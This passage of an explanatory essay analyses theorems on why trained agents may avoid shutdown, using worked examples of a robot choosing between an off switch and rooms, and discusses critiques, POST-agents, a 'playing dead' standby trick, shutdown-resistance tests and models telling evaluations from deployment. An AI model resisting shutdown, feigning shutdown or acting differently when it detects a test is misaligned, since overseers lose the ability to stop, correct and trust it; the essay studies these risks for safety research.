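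Suppose also that the robot's goal gives these four states the rewards 40, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Training fixes nothing about the order, so there are 24 possible arrangements:

| Reward for being off | Value of shutting down | Value of the best room | Arrangements | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 6 | Shut down |
| 3 | 3 | 400 | 6 | Enter a room |
| 2 | 2 | 400 | 6 | Enter a room |
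| 1 | 1 | 400 | 6 | Enter a room |

The robot avoids shutdown in 18 arrangements and shuts down in 6, a ratio of three to one. This is the minimum ratio the theorem guarantees with three recurrent states.

One arrangement in the top row of the table gives a reward of 40 for being off, 3 for the kitchen, 2 for the garage and 1 for the attic. The robot presses the switch, because 40 is more than the 30 it could get in the kitchen. Swapping the rewards for being off and the kitchen lets the robot get 400 in the kitchen and 3 for being off. Swapping with the garage or the attic instead lets the robot get 400 in that room. Each of the six arrangements in the top row gives three new ones this way, and these are the 18 arrangements in the other rows.

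If the largest reward is 10 instead of 40, the robot avoids shutdown in all 24 arrangements, although the theorem still guarantees only 18. When being off has the reward of 10, the best room has a reward of 3 and is worth 30, so the robot enters it. In every other arrangement, a room has the reward of 10 and is worth 100, so the robot enters that room.

In this building, the robot has a reason to shut down only if being off has at least ten times the reward of the best room. The guarantee of three-quarters is therefore a worst case, which arises when one of the four rewards is far larger than the rest. If the rewards were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutting down would be optimal in only about one in 4,000 draws. If they usually differed from one another by factors of a hundred or a thousand, it would be optimal in close to one in four. The theorem's bound covers both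 kinds of goal, so it is much lower than the roughly 3,999 in 4,000 draws in which avoiding shutdown is optimal under uniform rewards.

### Which distant states count

All three rooms were one step away, and a room that close passes its threshold at any γ above 0. Distance makes the condition harder to meet. If the agent's permanent stay in a state begins at step k, the earliest visit already has a weight of γ^(k−1), and the visit count is

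V = γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ).

This exceeds 1 when γ^(k−1) > 1 − γ. For a stay that begins at step 10, the condition is γ⁹ > 1 − γ, which holds only when γ is above about 0.82.

| Step at which the permanent stay begins | The state counts if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 |

Below the threshold, the swap can fail to stop the agent from shutting down. Suppose that γ = 0.8 and the agent's stay in a room begins at step 10, so that V is about 0.67. Being off has a reward of 5, the room has a reward of 4, and everything else the agent can reach has a reward of 0. Before the swap, shutting down is worth 5 and the room about 2.7, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 4 and the room about 3.4. The agent still shuts down, because the room's larger reward doesn't make up for the delay in reaching it.

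The threshold also depends on how often the agent can return to the distant state. If the agent could be there only on every other step, starting at step 10, the threshold would rise from 0.82 to about 0.86.

The value of n therefore depends on γ, and so does the strength of the guarantee. At γ = 0.9, a permanent stay counts if it begins by step 22, and at γ = 0.99 it counts if it begins by step 459. For example, a building might have two rooms next to the hallway and 97 more that the agent reaches at step 50, at the end of a long one-way corridor. At γ = 0.9, only the two nearby rooms count, and the theorem guarantees that two-thirds of the goals in each orbit avoid shutdown. At γ = 0.99, all 99 rooms count, and the guarantee rises to 99%. As γ approaches 1, n approaches the total number of recurrent states that the agent can reach from s_new.

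### The authors' list of assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar end their paper with six simplifying assumptions. They ask for future work that relaxes some of them and investigates how likely they are to hold.

- **The agent learns a goal during training.** They treat this as equivalent to learning a reward function.
- **The learned goal is a random choice from the training-compatible goal set.** This turns a share of goals into a probability.
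- **There are finitely many states and actions.** Each goal then has a finite number of rearrangements to count.
- **Rewards are nonnegative.** An agent on its way to a recurrent state then loses nothing by passing through other states.
- **The discount factor is high.** It has to exceed the threshold of at least one recurrent state that the agent can reach.
- **The new situation involves a significant distributional shift.** The agent can reach no training state from s_new. Krakovna later helped to write a paper on small changes instead, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*.

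## Which assumptions about rewards and the environment does the proof need?

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions, the last four of which concern rewards or the environment. The proof also relies on four conditions that are not on the list. Two of them appear elsewhere in the paper: the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, and it never entered the shutdown state in training. The third, that the agent can observe its whole environment, follows from using an MDP. The fourth, which the paper never mentions, is that the agent had no way of getting from its training states to the states whose rewards the proof rearranges.

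The examples below drop these conditions one at a time for the robot that can switch itself off or settle in one of three rooms. When all the conditions hold, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 40, 3, 2 and 1, the robot avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 arrangements of those rewards. Krakovna and Kramar give no numerical examples, so the robot calculations follow from their proof and definitions but are not results they report.

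### Negative rewards

If the four states instead have rewards of −1, −2, −3 and −4, the robot presses the switch in all 24 arrangements, because every room gives it a negative reward at every step and shutting down ends those rewards. The case for shutting down is weakest when being off has the −4 and a room has the −1, but that room is then worth −10, so the robot still shuts down.

Two steps of the proof fail if rewards can be negative. First, a visit count above 1 magnifies a state's reward, whether positive or negative, so being able to return to a state with negative reward is a reason to avoid it. Second, the agent may lose reward on its way to a recurrent state, so the reward from its visits there is no longer a lower bound on the policy's total reward.

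Krakovna and Kramar present nonnegative rewards as a simplification, but adding the same number to every reward can change every choice here, because the agent collects nothing after shutdown. Shutdown therefore adds 0, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the robot avoids shutdown in all 24 arrangements. When 5 is subtracted from each reward, it shuts down in all 24. In many other settings, the sign of a reward is only a convention. For example, if an environment never ends, adding the same number to every reward changes no choice.

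*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found the same reversal in a much more general setting. The paper studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and AIμ, a variant that knows its environment from the start. It defined death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. It let the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1 and treated the shortfall as the probability of death. It proved that, for an agent that maximizes reward, death is equivalent to entering an inescapable state with a reward of 0.

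If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to kill it, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore makes a self-preserving agent seek death. The value of death stays at 0 during this shift because it isn't one of the rewards specified in the model.

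Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. A designer could build an agent whose goal is to end its own existence, and once competent enough, it would destroy itself instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. Gunter and colleagues say it would be fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut itself down when it should be working.

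Goals with both positive and negative rewards fall in between. If the robot's four rewards are independent draws, uniform between −1 and 1, shutting down is optimal in about one draw in eight, compared with one in 4,000 when the draws lie between 0 and 1. When shutting down is optimal in the mixed case, it is almost always because all three rooms have negative rewards, and the chance of that halves with every extra room. So the tendency to avoid shutdown remains fairly strong when rewards have mixed signs, but it is no longer guaranteed for every orbit, because some orbits contain only negative rewards.

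### What happens after shutdown

Counting the shutdown reward only once is odd for some goals. If the robot's goal is a tidy building, the reward would presumably continue after the robot switches itself off, because the building stays tidy.

If the robot receives the reward for being off at every later step, as in Turner and colleagues' environment with two rooms, being off is worth ten times its reward, as a room is. Proposition 3 then fails as written. It requires more discounted visits to a recurrent state than to the shutdown state, which is impossible because an agent that is off is in the shutdown state at every step. The robot still makes the same choices, though. It goes wherever the reward is highest, so it shuts down in 6 arrangements and enters a room in the other 18.

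The example still holds because the robot can be in any of the rooms at every step, starting with the first. Suppose instead that the rooms are three corridors on a guard's route, where the robot has to keep moving, and that the robot is so patient that it cares only about its average reward per step. If the four rewards are 6, 5, 1 and 0, the robot shuts down when being off has the 6, because the corridors average 2, and when being off has the 5, because they average about 2.3. It patrols only when being off has the 1 or the 0, which is 12 of the 24 arrangements. If the robot received the reward for being off only once, it would patrol in all 24.

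The proof also treats shutdown as a single state. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that this assumption matters in Turner and colleagues' model by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the robot's building, with nine Dreamland states and three rooms, a very patient robot would go to Dreamland in three-quarters of the arrangements.

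Thorstad sees a dilemma here. Someone who accepts the result has to admit that the danger is easy to fix, because developers can teach their agents about Dreamland. The alternative is to reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them alike, so Dreamland would appeal to it no more than an ordinary off switch. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but points out that it gives up the counting that made shutdown look unlikely. The reply is hard to resist, and it also applies to rooms, since an agent's goal need not depend on how finely the modeller divides them.

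### Short-sighted agents

In the robot's building the discount factor hardly matters. Even at γ = 0.5, where a room is worth only twice its reward, the robot avoids shutdown in 18 arrangements. It matters when the rooms are far away. Put them at the end of a long one-way corridor, so that the robot's stay in a room begins at step 10, and let nothing on the way pay anything:

| γ | Value of a room with a reward of 1 | Arrangements in which the robot avoids shutdown |
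|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.87 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 18 |
| 0.65 | 0.06 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0 |

The theorem's guarantee for rooms at this distance requires a γ above about 0.82, but the robot still behaves as the theorem predicts at somewhat lower values, because a reward of 40 can make up for a long delay. But at γ = 0.5, a room with a reward of 40 is worth only about 0.16 from the hallway, which is less than the smallest reward the robot could get for being off.

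A bad goal can therefore be harmless in this respect if the agent is impatient enough. Gunter and colleagues note that some objectives don't reflect human values but still encourage shutdown, for example because they discount the future heavily. However, an impatient agent also neglects the later consequences of everything else it does. It is also unclear how a developer would ensure that an agent is impatient. Developers choose a γ for the training algorithm, but the γ in the proof belongs to the goal the agent has learned, and the proof doesn't show that the two must match.

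### Doors the agent never opened

Rearranging a goal's rewards can remove it from the training-compatible set, as in the earlier example of the unopened side door. Krakovna and Kramar justify the rearranging by observing that the rewards of unvisited states "don't change the rewards received on the training data". That is true, but it leaves out the rewards the agent would have received from actions it didn't take.

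Theorem 2 assumes that the agent cannot travel from the new situation back to the training states, but it allows travel in the other direction. For example, if the robot spent all of training in a workshop and never opened a one-way door to the new hallway, every condition of the theorem would still hold, because the robot could not return from the hallway to the workshop.

Now suppose the robot's goal gives 400 to being off, 40 to the workshop, 3, 2 and 1 to the three rooms, and 0 to the hallway. Staying in the workshop is worth 10 × 40 = 400. Going through the door to press the switch takes one extra step, so it is worth 0.9 × 400 = 360. Staying is better, so the goal fits what the robot did in training. If somebody puts this robot in the hallway, it shuts down, because the best room is worth only 30.

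The next step of the proof is to swap the reward for being off with the reward for being in the kitchen. The kitchen is now worth 4,000 from the hallway and 3,600 from the workshop. A robot with this goal would have left the workshop during training, because it could get the large reward at every step in the kitchen rather than only once by being off. The actual robot stayed, so the new goal is not in the training-compatible set. Swapping with the reward for the garage or the attic fails for the same reason.

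This invalidates the number in the theorem as well as one step of its proof. There are 720 ways to arrange the six rewards among the six states, and 144 of them fit the robot's behaviour in training. In the hallway, the robot avoids shutdown in 96 of these and shuts down in 48, a ratio of two to one rather than the three to one stated in the theorem. Most goals that fit the training still favour avoiding shutdown in this example, but the theorem as stated is too strong. The proof works if we add the condition that training had no such door, because the rewards of the rearranged states then cannot affect which action was best in training.

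CoinRun meets the condition because nothing the agent does in a level with the coin at the end can take it to a level with the coin in the middle. A simulator with no connection to the outside world would meet it too. A household robot that keeps learning in the house where it works probably would not, because it could have walked into most of the rooms it has never entered.

An agent that ignores a door reveals something about its goal only if it knew what was behind the door. The agents in the proof know this, because an optimal policy takes every consequence into account. A real robot often would not know, and then we would learn much less about its goal from seeing it stay in the workshop. Only because real agents differ from those in the theorem in this way, the gap in the proof is probably less serious for them than we would conclude from the robot's numbers.

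### Training with the off switch

The swaps are no longer available if the robot shut itself down in training. Suppose that in its training building it pressed the switch although it could have stayed in a storeroom with a reward of 2. Its goal must then give being off a reward of at least 20. In the new building, where the rewards are 40, 3, 2 and 1, only the six arrangements that assign 40 to being off fit this history, and the robot shuts down in all of them. Each swap would give being off a reward too low to explain what the robot did in training.

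This kind of training doesn't work for every set of rewards. If the rewards are 40, 30, 2 and 1, the reward for being off can be either 40 or 30, and the robot avoids shutdown in both cases because the other large reward is in a room. Training set a minimum reward for being off, but it didn't limit the rewards of rooms the robot had never seen.

It also matters whether being off in one building is the same state as being off in another. If a state includes the surroundings, being off in a new building is a new state for the robot, and the theorem applies again in full. Thorstad finds this treatment of new situations implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal albino snakes, and Thorstad expects an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests to do so in similar states too. The proof excludes this kind of learning because it draws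 goals at random.

Nobody in the shutdown setting asks the agent to stop, either; it just has a switch within reach. Criticizing an earlier theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Thorstad points out that a request changes the choice. The request is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's preferences may prefer to keep running but still switch off when they ask. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

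The obvious remedy is to train agents to accept shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, thinks developers should try this, but gives four reasons why it might fail:

- Developers might reward the wrong behaviour.
- The agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards.
- Developers can't check which lesson it has learned.
- The agent might start working against its developers partway through training.

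These stem from the difficulty of defining what counts as resisting shutdown. An agent is resisting if it stays on by manipulating its user, but not if it stays on by satisfying them. This distinction depends on what people want, which makes it complicated to teach.

Thornley therefore proposes teaching agents something simpler, which is to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST). A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Here, an agent counts as preferring one option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. A POST-agent might always choose a short life with two paperclips over an equally short life with one, but choose at random between either of these and a long life with a hundred.

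No reward function can represent a POST-agent's preferences, because it would have to give the long life the same value as one paperclip and also the same value as two. Every goal in Krakovna and Kramar's proof is a reward function, so their theorem doesn't cover POST-agents.

In their shutdown setting, where the switch is certain to work, a POST-agent would choose at random between pressing it and carrying on. That is hardly reassuring. Thornley answers that a competent agent never treats the time of its shutdown as certain, whatever it does, so its real choices are between different mixtures of the same possible lengths. He illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips:

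| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |

An agent that resists shutdown gives up a paperclip at the first step. An ordinary maximizer resists anyway, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. A POST-agent only has preferences between lives of the same length. Whether its life is short or long, it gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown, so it allows it. This conclusion doesn't follow from POST alone. It also requires that the agent won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another when it has no preference between them. Thornley compares the agent to a customer who likes all the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel equally and so has no reason to bribe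 the person spinning it.

The argument works only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. Thornley thinks it almost always does, but discusses exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only off button because that was the best site. Or it might treat having resisted and survived as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make ten paperclips at the second step instead of two. Resisting would then be better in the long life and worse in the short one, and POST would not settle whether the agent resists. Thornley expects an agent in that position to put so little effort into resisting that it would almost certainly fail.

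To produce POST-agents, he proposes reducing an agent's reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, while preventing it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Hiding this information is essential because a fully observed MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

Thorstad describes a test of this method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) in gridworlds, simple games on a grid of squares. Their agents learned to choose almost evenly among the possible game lengths, and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that the method can make agents less useful. In a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, an ordinary agent presses the button when that brings more coins, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thornley argues that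 POST-agents can still be useful, since they can give up a gain now for a larger one later. But that does not help when being useful requires running for longer, as in Thorstad's example.

### Infinite and partly hidden environments

Having finitely many states keeps the number of rearrangements finite, and it also ensures that an agent running forever returns to some state again and again. In an infinite environment, the agent may never return to any state. For example, if the robot's state includes a counter that goes up by one at every step and never resets, the kitchen at step 7 and the kitchen at step 8 are different states, and the robot can be in each only once. No state is recurrent, so n is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the robot can still spend forever in the kitchen. If the counter resets every thousand steps, there are recurrent states again, but each can occur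 only once every thousand steps, and one that first occurs at step 500 counts only if γ is above about 0.999.

Gunter and colleagues defend the use of MDPs for their own theorems against the complaints that the policy has to be fixed, that there can be only finitely many states, and that the agent has to see everything. They answer the first complaint by making the agent's memory part of the state. For Krakovna and Kramar's proof, this has the same drawback as the counter, since a robot that remembers nine visits to the kitchen is in a different state from one that remembers ten. Gunter and colleagues answer the second complaint by arguing that a sufficiently fine grid of discrete states can approximate a continuous world, and the third by arguing that an ordinary MDP can nearly replicate any partly observed one. But the usual way to construct such an MDP is to treat the agent's probabilities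 for what it cannot see as the state, and there are infinitely many possible probabilities, so the number of states is again infinite.

Krakovna and Kramar do not list full observation among their assumptions, but their agent needs it to tell that it is somewhere new. If a robot's camera shows the same picture in a new hallway as in one from training, the robot will do what it did in training, because its policy can only respond to the picture. Training has already settled that choice, so rearranging the rewards of the new rooms does not change it.

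The agent also has to know what the switch does, although it has never been off. Martin and colleagues' results on AIXI, an agent that has to learn about its environment, show how hard this is to learn from experience. The longer AIXI survives in a risky environment, the more confident it becomes that the environment is safe, because only its own death could prove otherwise, and it can't learn from that. Under certain conditions, its estimate of the risk from the actions it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the true risk is. It can still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, but it can't have learned this by jumping. Likewise, a robot that has never been off would have to learn what the switch does in some way other than by pressing it.

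## What if the new situation is only slightly different from training?

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem covers an agent in an entirely new situation, with no way back to any state it saw in training. Many real changes are smaller, such as an off switch that starts to stick or a user who words a request differently. Gunter and colleagues therefore asked whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment still does so in a similar one.

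In the paper's model, an environment contains a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it has entered. The designers choose the set, which could contain only the state of being off, or also states in which the agent has handed control to people. The paper proves one result for agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function, and another for a fixed policy, such as a language model.

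### How far apart are two environments?

The first result needs a number for how similar two environments are. It uses the bisimulation metric, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) presented in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. This is all or nothing, so a tiny change in one probability is enough to break it. The metric replaces it with a distance:

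d(s, s′) = max over actions of [c_R × difference in reward + c_T × difference in next states]

The two weights add up to 1, and c_T must be at least γ. The difference in next states is the smallest total amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one set of probabilities into the other. How far it moves is measured by the same metric, so the definition is circular, but one can calculate the distances by setting them all to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle.

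Suppose a robot does a one-step job in a workshop and earns a reward of 10. It then enters a hallway with an off switch, and the workshop door locks behind it. Each step in the hallway has a reward of −1 and being off has a reward of 0, so the robot should press the switch immediately to maximize its reward. A second building is identical except that the switch fails one time in a hundred. Here γ = 0.9, and the weights are 0.1 on rewards and 0.9 on next states.

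The hallway and the off state are 1 apart, because a robot that keeps waiting in the hallway loses 1 at every step (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1). Pressing the switch has the same outcome probabilities in both buildings, except that 1% of the probability moves from "off" to "hallway". The two hallways are therefore 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009 apart.

The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state to its closest counterpart in the other environment. For the two buildings, this is also 0.009. The metric works only if both environments have the same actions, as *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out. The metric is also sensitive to reward scale. Doubling every reward changes no optimal choice, but it makes the new environment look different from the old one.

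### When a small change is harmless

A policy is within ε of optimal if, from every state, it loses less than ε of the discounted reward it could have had. Suppose that every such policy in the original environment reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. Gunter and colleagues proved that there is then some distance δ such that, in any environment less than δ away from the original, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. This holds provided that no unsafe state is within √δ of a safe one.

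The proof first merges bisimilar states. If the new environment is close enough, each of its states then has exactly one counterpart in the old one, and any policy can be carried back from new to old. Values differ little between the two environments, so a policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new one is within ε of optimal in the old one, where it reaches safety in N steps or fewer. The transition probabilities also differ little, and this adds at most one step to the average. (The choice of ε/2 and N + 1 is for convenience, since a smaller δ makes both changes as small as one likes.)

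In the building with the sticky switch, a robot that always presses needs 1.01 presses on average instead of 1.

The paper acknowledges that its definition of "safe" is weak. A robot that ignores its off switch still counts as safe with N = 10,000 if it has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking down at each step and stays off afterward. An agent can also count as safe if it resists being turned off and does harm before it eventually shuts down.

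### Playing dead

The theorem is false without the condition on √δ. Suppose the robot has a standby state instead of an off state. On standby it earns nothing and does nothing, but it can leave a timer running that has a one in a thousand chance at each step of waking it up in the workshop. There it earns another 10, walks into the hallway, presses the switch and goes back on standby, where it stays for about a thousand steps on average. It repeats this forever and is never off.

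Under the metric, standby is only about 0.017 away from off, and the two environments are also about 0.017 apart. With a one in a million chance of waking, the distance falls to about 0.000017, yet the robot still never shuts down. So an arbitrarily small change can take an agent from always shutting down to never doing so. This happens because the metric discounts the future and the definition of safety doesn't. At γ = 0.9, a difference that takes a thousand steps to show up adds almost nothing to the distance.

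The theorem's extra condition rules this out. At a distance of 0.017, it requires that nothing unsafe is within √0.017 (about 0.13) of the off state, but standby is much closer than that. Making the timer slower doesn't help, because it shrinks the distance from standby to off faster than the square root of that distance.

Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to the behaviour of digital organisms in computational evolution experiments, citing Lehman, Clune and colleagues' (2018) collection of researchers' anecdotes, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They add that one could call the behaviour deceptive. That seems too strong for the example in their proof, where every route to the off state now leads to the fake one. The agent can't shut down no matter what it does, so we can't infer its preferences from its failure to shut down.

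The robot would have a real choice if the hallway had always had two off switches and only one of them now led to standby. Being off is worth 0, while standby with the timer running is worth about 0.08, since the robot may get to work again. An optimal robot therefore picks the switch that leads to standby, but a nearly optimal one might pick either because the difference is so small.

One could also use an undiscounted metric. Standby would then no longer be close to off, because the robot on standby with its timer running is certain to wake up eventually. But undiscounted distances can be infinite, and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives conditions under which they are finite.

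### Why the goal has to be known

We can apply the first result to an agent only if we know which reward function it is nearly optimal for in both the old and new environments. Gunter and colleagues say that the result does not avoid goal misgeneralization.

Suppose a third building is the same as the first except for a red lamp in the hallway, and there were no red lamps in training. The lamp changes no transition and no training reward, so the distance between the buildings under the training reward is exactly 0, and the theorem implies that a nearly optimal robot will still press the switch. But suppose the robot has learned a goal that gives +1 for each step spent near a red lamp and otherwise matches the training reward. This goal fits everything the robot did in training, but under it the hallways of the first and third buildings are 2 apart. In the third building, staying by the lamp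 is worth 10 and being off is worth 0, so the robot stays.

This also explains why the stability theorem doesn't contradict Krakovna and Kramar's. Their proof rearranges the rewards of states the agent never visited, whereas the stability theorem assumes those rewards are known and close to the old ones.

The same problem affects Thorstad's expectation that an agent which has learned to honour shutdown requests will also honour them in similar states. This is reasonable to expect of many systems, but we can't use the bisimulation metric to prove it, because we would need to know how the agent's goal applies to the new state before we could tell whether the two states are similar for the agent.

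### A language model as a fixed policy

The second result needs no reward function. It takes the policy as given, which suits a language model that its developers have finished training and can run as often as they like.

Gunter and colleagues treat a language model as a policy that gives each possible next token, or unit of text, a probability. The model converts its input into lists of numbers, called embeddings, as the text passes through the network's layers. The state is the embedding at some chosen layer, together with any facts about the world that the model cannot access. An action is a token that the model produces, and the environment determines what input comes next. If a user rewords a question slightly, the embeddings change slightly, and so do the token probabilities.

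Safety is now the probability that the model ever reaches a safe state. This allows for the fact that a language model gives nearly every possible output some tiny probability. The size of a change to the environment is

½ × |S| × b × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in transition probabilities),

where |S| is the number of states and b is a limit on how fast the token probabilities can change as an embedding moves.

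The theorem states that safety can jump up after a tiny change but can't suddenly drop. If an agent is stuck in an endless loop, adding a minute chance of shutdown at each step raises its probability of shutting down from 0 to 1. In the other direction, for small enough changes,

loss of safety < L × (1 + L) × (number of safe states) × (size of the change).

L is 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent may still reach safety. If the agent has the same chance of leaving those states at every step, L is the average number of steps until it leaves.

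Playing dead is consistent with this result because redirecting the switch from off to standby moves a whole unit of probability, which this measure counts as a large change no matter how slow the timer is.

### How large a change do the bounds allow?

The second bound gets worse roughly with the square of L. With a single safe state, it gives these limits:

| L | Loss of safety per unit of change | Change that keeps the loss below one percentage point |
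|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.00009 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 0.00000001 |

The bound can also be very loose. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, and a change to the environment adds a 0.1% chance per step of entering a loop it never leaves. Its probability of ever shutting down falls from 100% to about 99%. The size of this change is 0.002, so the bound, if it applies to a change this large, allows a loss of up to 22 percentage points.

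For a language model, the number of states is a bigger problem. With L = 10, a million states and b = 1, the embeddings of all the states together could move by no more than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. Gunter and colleagues reply that nobody has to examine every state, because developers can estimate a model's safety by running it many times in a sandbox. That gives an estimate for the original environment, but the formula for the size of a change still depends on the number of states.

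Gunter and colleagues say that language models have a bounded derivative and that one can compute its maximum, b, efficiently. The first claim needs a qualification. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that attention, the operation that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another, has no limit on its rate of change over all possible inputs, though it has one if the inputs stay within a bounded region. The second claim looks wrong, because computing the exact limit for a neural network is NP-hard, according to *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026). In practice, researchers use upper bounds instead.

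Those upper bounds can be enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with a guaranteed limit on how fast the output can change with the input. With a limit of 10, a 145-million-parameter model predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time. To match the 39% of an ordinary model, they had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴. The true maximum may be far lower, since the numbers inside the network stayed small on real text. The second theorem also needs a limit only near the states in question, and only from the chosen layer onwards. Even so, a limit like 10²⁶⁴ is too large for the formula to certify a language model's safety.

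The first result has different practical problems. Its δ may be tiny, and the computation needed for the metric grows, in the worst case, with about the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the size of both environments can multiply the work by more than 30. The paper also describes near-optimal agents for real-world goals as extremely unlikely, although they may be achievable in constrained settings such as chess.

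### Tests that look different from deployment

Developers could try to keep the change small by making deployment resemble testing as closely as possible. Gunter and colleagues have this use in mind, but warn that it gets harder as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart.

Later measurements support the warning. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations on test-like and deployment-like prompts, then checked how well this direction separated new prompts. The separation improved as models grew from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Across 35 models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the clearest signal a little before the middle of the network, and Gunter and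 colleagues suggest taking the embeddings from the middle layers.

It is unclear whether such methods detect that a model recognizes a test or only that benchmark questions have a recognizable format (*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, 2026). The bound is the same either way, because the embeddings are far apart in both cases. Whether the distance affects behaviour matters more, and the evidence on that is mildly reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that pushing activations along this direction at a single layer hardly changed behaviour in three models. This result doesn't improve the bound, which has to assume the worst direction.

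A short edit to a prompt can also be a large change. In shutdown tests that Thorstad describes, adding an instruction to comply cut resistance in two models from at least 88% of runs to 2% or less.

### Later work

Researchers have developed the mathematics further, though mostly for other purposes. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proves that the version of the metric for two environments has the basic properties of a distance, and uses it to put an upper limit on how much reward a policy can lose when it moves from one environment to another. This doesn't limit the time until shutdown, because an agent can lose almost no reward and still never shut down, as the robot on standby does.

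Gunter and colleagues also suggested measuring change by KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Developers already use it when they fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. But staying close to a safe original may not keep the fine-tuned model safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed that this kind of penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the original model only predicts what a trusted agent would do. They think current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment on a language model gave some evidence that the problem matters in practice.

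Nobody seems to have published a direct test of either stability theorem on a trained agent. Gunter and colleagues proposed what is probably the most useful experiment, checking whether agents that meet the theorems' conditions keep accepting shutdown after changes that look small to people but are too large for the proofs to cover. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, could make that experiment easier with language models.

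## Does a trained network have a goal in the sense the theorem needs?

Krakovna and Kramar's first assumption is that the agent learns a goal in training, which they treat as equivalent to learning a reward function. When they posted their result on an online forum in 2023, Turner, whose theorems they built on, objected that this is not true of real networks.

Turner accepted that an agent might learn something other than the training reward, and Krakovna and Kramar cite him on this point. He objected to their assumption that the network instead contains some other function from situations to numbers and acts to maximize the discounted sum of those numbers. He thought this highly improbable, because nothing in how training works requires it.

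### What a reward does to a network

In 2022, Turner had argued that reward is not the optimization target of trained agents. His argument is about policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that includes the one Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun. In the simplest version, the algorithm adjusts every weight (a number inside the network) after the agent has acted:

change in weight = learning rate × reward × slope

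The slope is how fast the logarithm of the probability of the action just taken rises as that weight rises. A rewarded action therefore becomes more likely, and the weights that most affect its probability change most.

A made-up miniature of CoinRun shows what this leaves in the network. The network chooses between left and right using two weights. The first pushes it right whatever it sees, and the second pushes it towards the coin, but only a fifth as strongly, because the coin takes up few pixels. The chance of going right is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the first weight plus a fifth of the second if the coin is on the right, or minus a fifth of the second if it is on the left. In training the coin is always on the right and is worth 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the network goes left, the reward is 0 and the weights don't change. If it goes right on its first try, the first weight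 rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the second by 0.1.

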